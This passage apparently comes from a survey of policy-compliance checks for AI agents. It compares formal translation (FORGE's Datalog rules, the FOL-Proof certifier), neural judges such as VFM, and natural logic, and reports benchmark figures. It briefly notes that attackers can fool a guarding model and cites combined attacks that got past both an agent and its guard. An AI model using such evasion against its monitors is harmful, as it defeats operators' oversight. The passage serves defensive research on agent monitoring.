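All these systems apply their formal rules reliably, but an operator needs to know whether the formal rules mean the same as the written ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, proposes "mutual entailment" as the standard. Let *N* be the policy in natural language and *P* its formal version, and let *D* be the decision that each implies for an action *a* in a situation *s*. The translation is correct if

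$$D_N(s,a) = D_P(s,a)$$

for every action in every situation that the system can reach.

Nobody can check this directly. A program can compute the right-hand side, but the left-hand side depends on how someone interprets the English, which may be ambiguous. Any automatic procedure for deciding what the English implies can be wrong. The proof in interwhen doesn't avoid this problem, because it shows only that the verifier matches the specification, and a person still has to make sure the specification matches the policy.

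FORGE's Datalog rules for its airline policy are looser than the written policy. The written policy requires the customer's confirmation before each change, but the Datalog rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, for any reservation, so a customer's "yes" to a new seat could authorise a cancellation. The Datalog version also omits the written policy's limit of one tool call at a time. Agents made several calls at once in about a third of the airline turns in which they called tools, whether or not FORGE was running.

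*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to make the standard more manageable, all of which are still open research problems:

- fix what the policy's terms refer to, such as which data counts as sensitive
- restrict the English or the formal language enough to make checking reliable
- build translators with a known limit on how far the two versions can disagree

A company's own ontology would help define the terms in its rules, and a controlled policy language would make the rules easier to check. Natural logic would benefit from both too, because it avoids translation only for the few rules that a prover can use almost as written.

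### Testing a translation against a grammar

Clark and Katz check translations without relying on a second language model's opinion. Their program, FOL-Proof, takes an English sentence and a model's translation of it into first-order logic. It parses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand, and derives a formula φ for each reading that the grammar allows. It then gives the following formula to a solver, where ψ is the model's translation:

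$$\neg(\varphi \leftrightarrow \psi)$$

If the solver shows that this can never be true, φ and ψ are equivalent, and FOL-Proof certifies the translation. If ψ matches none of the readings and the search was complete, FOL-Proof rejects it. Otherwise it abstains.

Clark and Katz applied FOL-Proof to three sets of reasoning problems. A separate program could answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the translation of every sentence involved. In the table, "unchecked" refers to the single translator that led to the most correct answers when the program used its formulas without certification.

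| Benchmark | Correct reference translations certified | Questions answered with strict gating | Accuracy on those | Accuracy of unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 77.8% | 25.5% | 100% | 87.2% |
| RuleTaker | 100% | 70.2% | 100% | 88.9% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 98.8% |

The models that wrote the translations were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Better translators would probably greatly raise the share of questions answered on RuleTaker and PrOntoQA, where FOL-Proof certified every correct formula. They would help less on ProofWriter, where FOL-Proof abstained on 22% of the correct formulas. Such losses compound when every sentence needs a certificate. If each sentence independently had a 78% chance of certification, FOL-Proof would certify all the sentences in only 29% of five-sentence problems.

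Abstentions would be less of a problem for a company, because each rule needs a certificate only once and a person can review the rules on which FOL-Proof abstains. The bigger uncertainty is whether the method would work on real policies. The three benchmarks use simple, artificial sentences in a few fixed patterns, and Clark and Katz still had to prepare a separate profile for each benchmark, specifying how its formulas represent names and categories. FOL-Proof's logic also lacks equality, so it can't express "at most five passengers" as a count.

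A certificate shows that a formula matches some reading of a sentence, which may not be the reading the sentence's author intended. FOL-Proof certified "no A is P" as a translation of sentences like "Some A is not P", because the grammar allows that unusual reading. A rule such as "All agents may not view payroll records" carries a similar risk, since it can mean that no agent may view them or only that not every agent may.

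FOL-Proof can also help a model repair its mistakes. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and gave a model up to three more attempts at each. The model produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases without feedback and 22.8% with a short diagnosis of the error. When the feedback included the formulas that the grammar allowed, the success rate rose to 62.6%, but the model could then copy one of them.

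### Asking a model to judge

A learned judge needs no formal version of the rule. It can apply a vague rule, such as a ban on unreasonable refunds, and recognise a paraphrase that nobody has listed. Pitis and colleagues' neural verifier, VFM, largely removes what used to be the main practical worry, the time it takes to check a long policy. It gives one of three verdicts on each criterion and can check 1,000 criteria in under two seconds, which is fast enough to apply the hundreds of checks in a long system prompt before every tool call.

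Checking more criteria raises the chance of a false alarm, as checking more rules does with a prover. If each criterion independently gave a false alarm 0.1% of the time, a harmless action would have a 63% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 checks. The criteria are easier to read than Datalog, but they can also omit or distort a rule.

Judges can also be poor at spotting small logical errors. Clark and Katz asked a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, whether formulas correctly translated English sentences. On ProofWriter, it rejected 97.8% of the formulas that contained one deliberate error. On longer sentences, it rejected only 49.9% of the flawed formulas and accepted 98.8% of the correct ones. Cedar's soft critic has a similar task. Current frontier models would surely do better than Qwen2.5, but an operator would have to measure how much better.

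*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against using a model as the only check on an agent's actions, because a model's behaviour has no precise specification to verify and an attacker can write text that misleads the model. The paper cites research in which attackers prepared separate attacks on an agent and on the model guarding it, then combined them to get past both. An attacker can't sway a prover directly with persuasive text, but can still mislead a model that writes the action descriptions the prover checks.

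Several systems therefore give a judge a limited role within a set of formal rules. In the in-car system, a language model can confirm or dismiss uncertain findings, but it can't overrule certain ones. FORGE lets a Datalog rule call a language model to check a condition that code can't test. In one demonstration, a manager's assistant asked another agent when an employee was free. The policy banned giving reasons for the employee's absences, but the first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. The model detected the reasons, the Datalog rule blocked the reply, and the second attempt gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that privacy would be breached if the model missed a reason, and that the model's error rate under attack is unknown.

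Natural logic could handle part of the work in a similar way, as in the hybrids that run the prover first. The table compares natural logic with the two alternatives.

| | Formal translation | Learned judge | Natural logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | bans, duties, totals and order in time; vague words only with a model's help | any rule in plain language, including vague ones, but with errors that are hard to predict | nine of the 57 airline rules directly and 42 more with rewording or lookups |
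| Explanation | the formal rule that fired and the facts behind it | a written reason, which may not reflect how the model reached its verdict | a series of English sentences with the relation at each step |
| Speed | under a millisecond for a typical FORGE decision | under two seconds for 1,000 criteria with VFM | 3.5 seconds for 100 sentence pairs with LangPro, using ready-made parses |
| Upkeep | translate and check each changed rule; keep the data current | revise the criteria; retest after every change of model | check the parse of each changed rule; keep the facts about words and the company current |
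| What the operator must trust | the translation, the data and the code that intercepts actions | the model, even when an attacker has written part of its input | the parse, the facts, any rewording and the action description |
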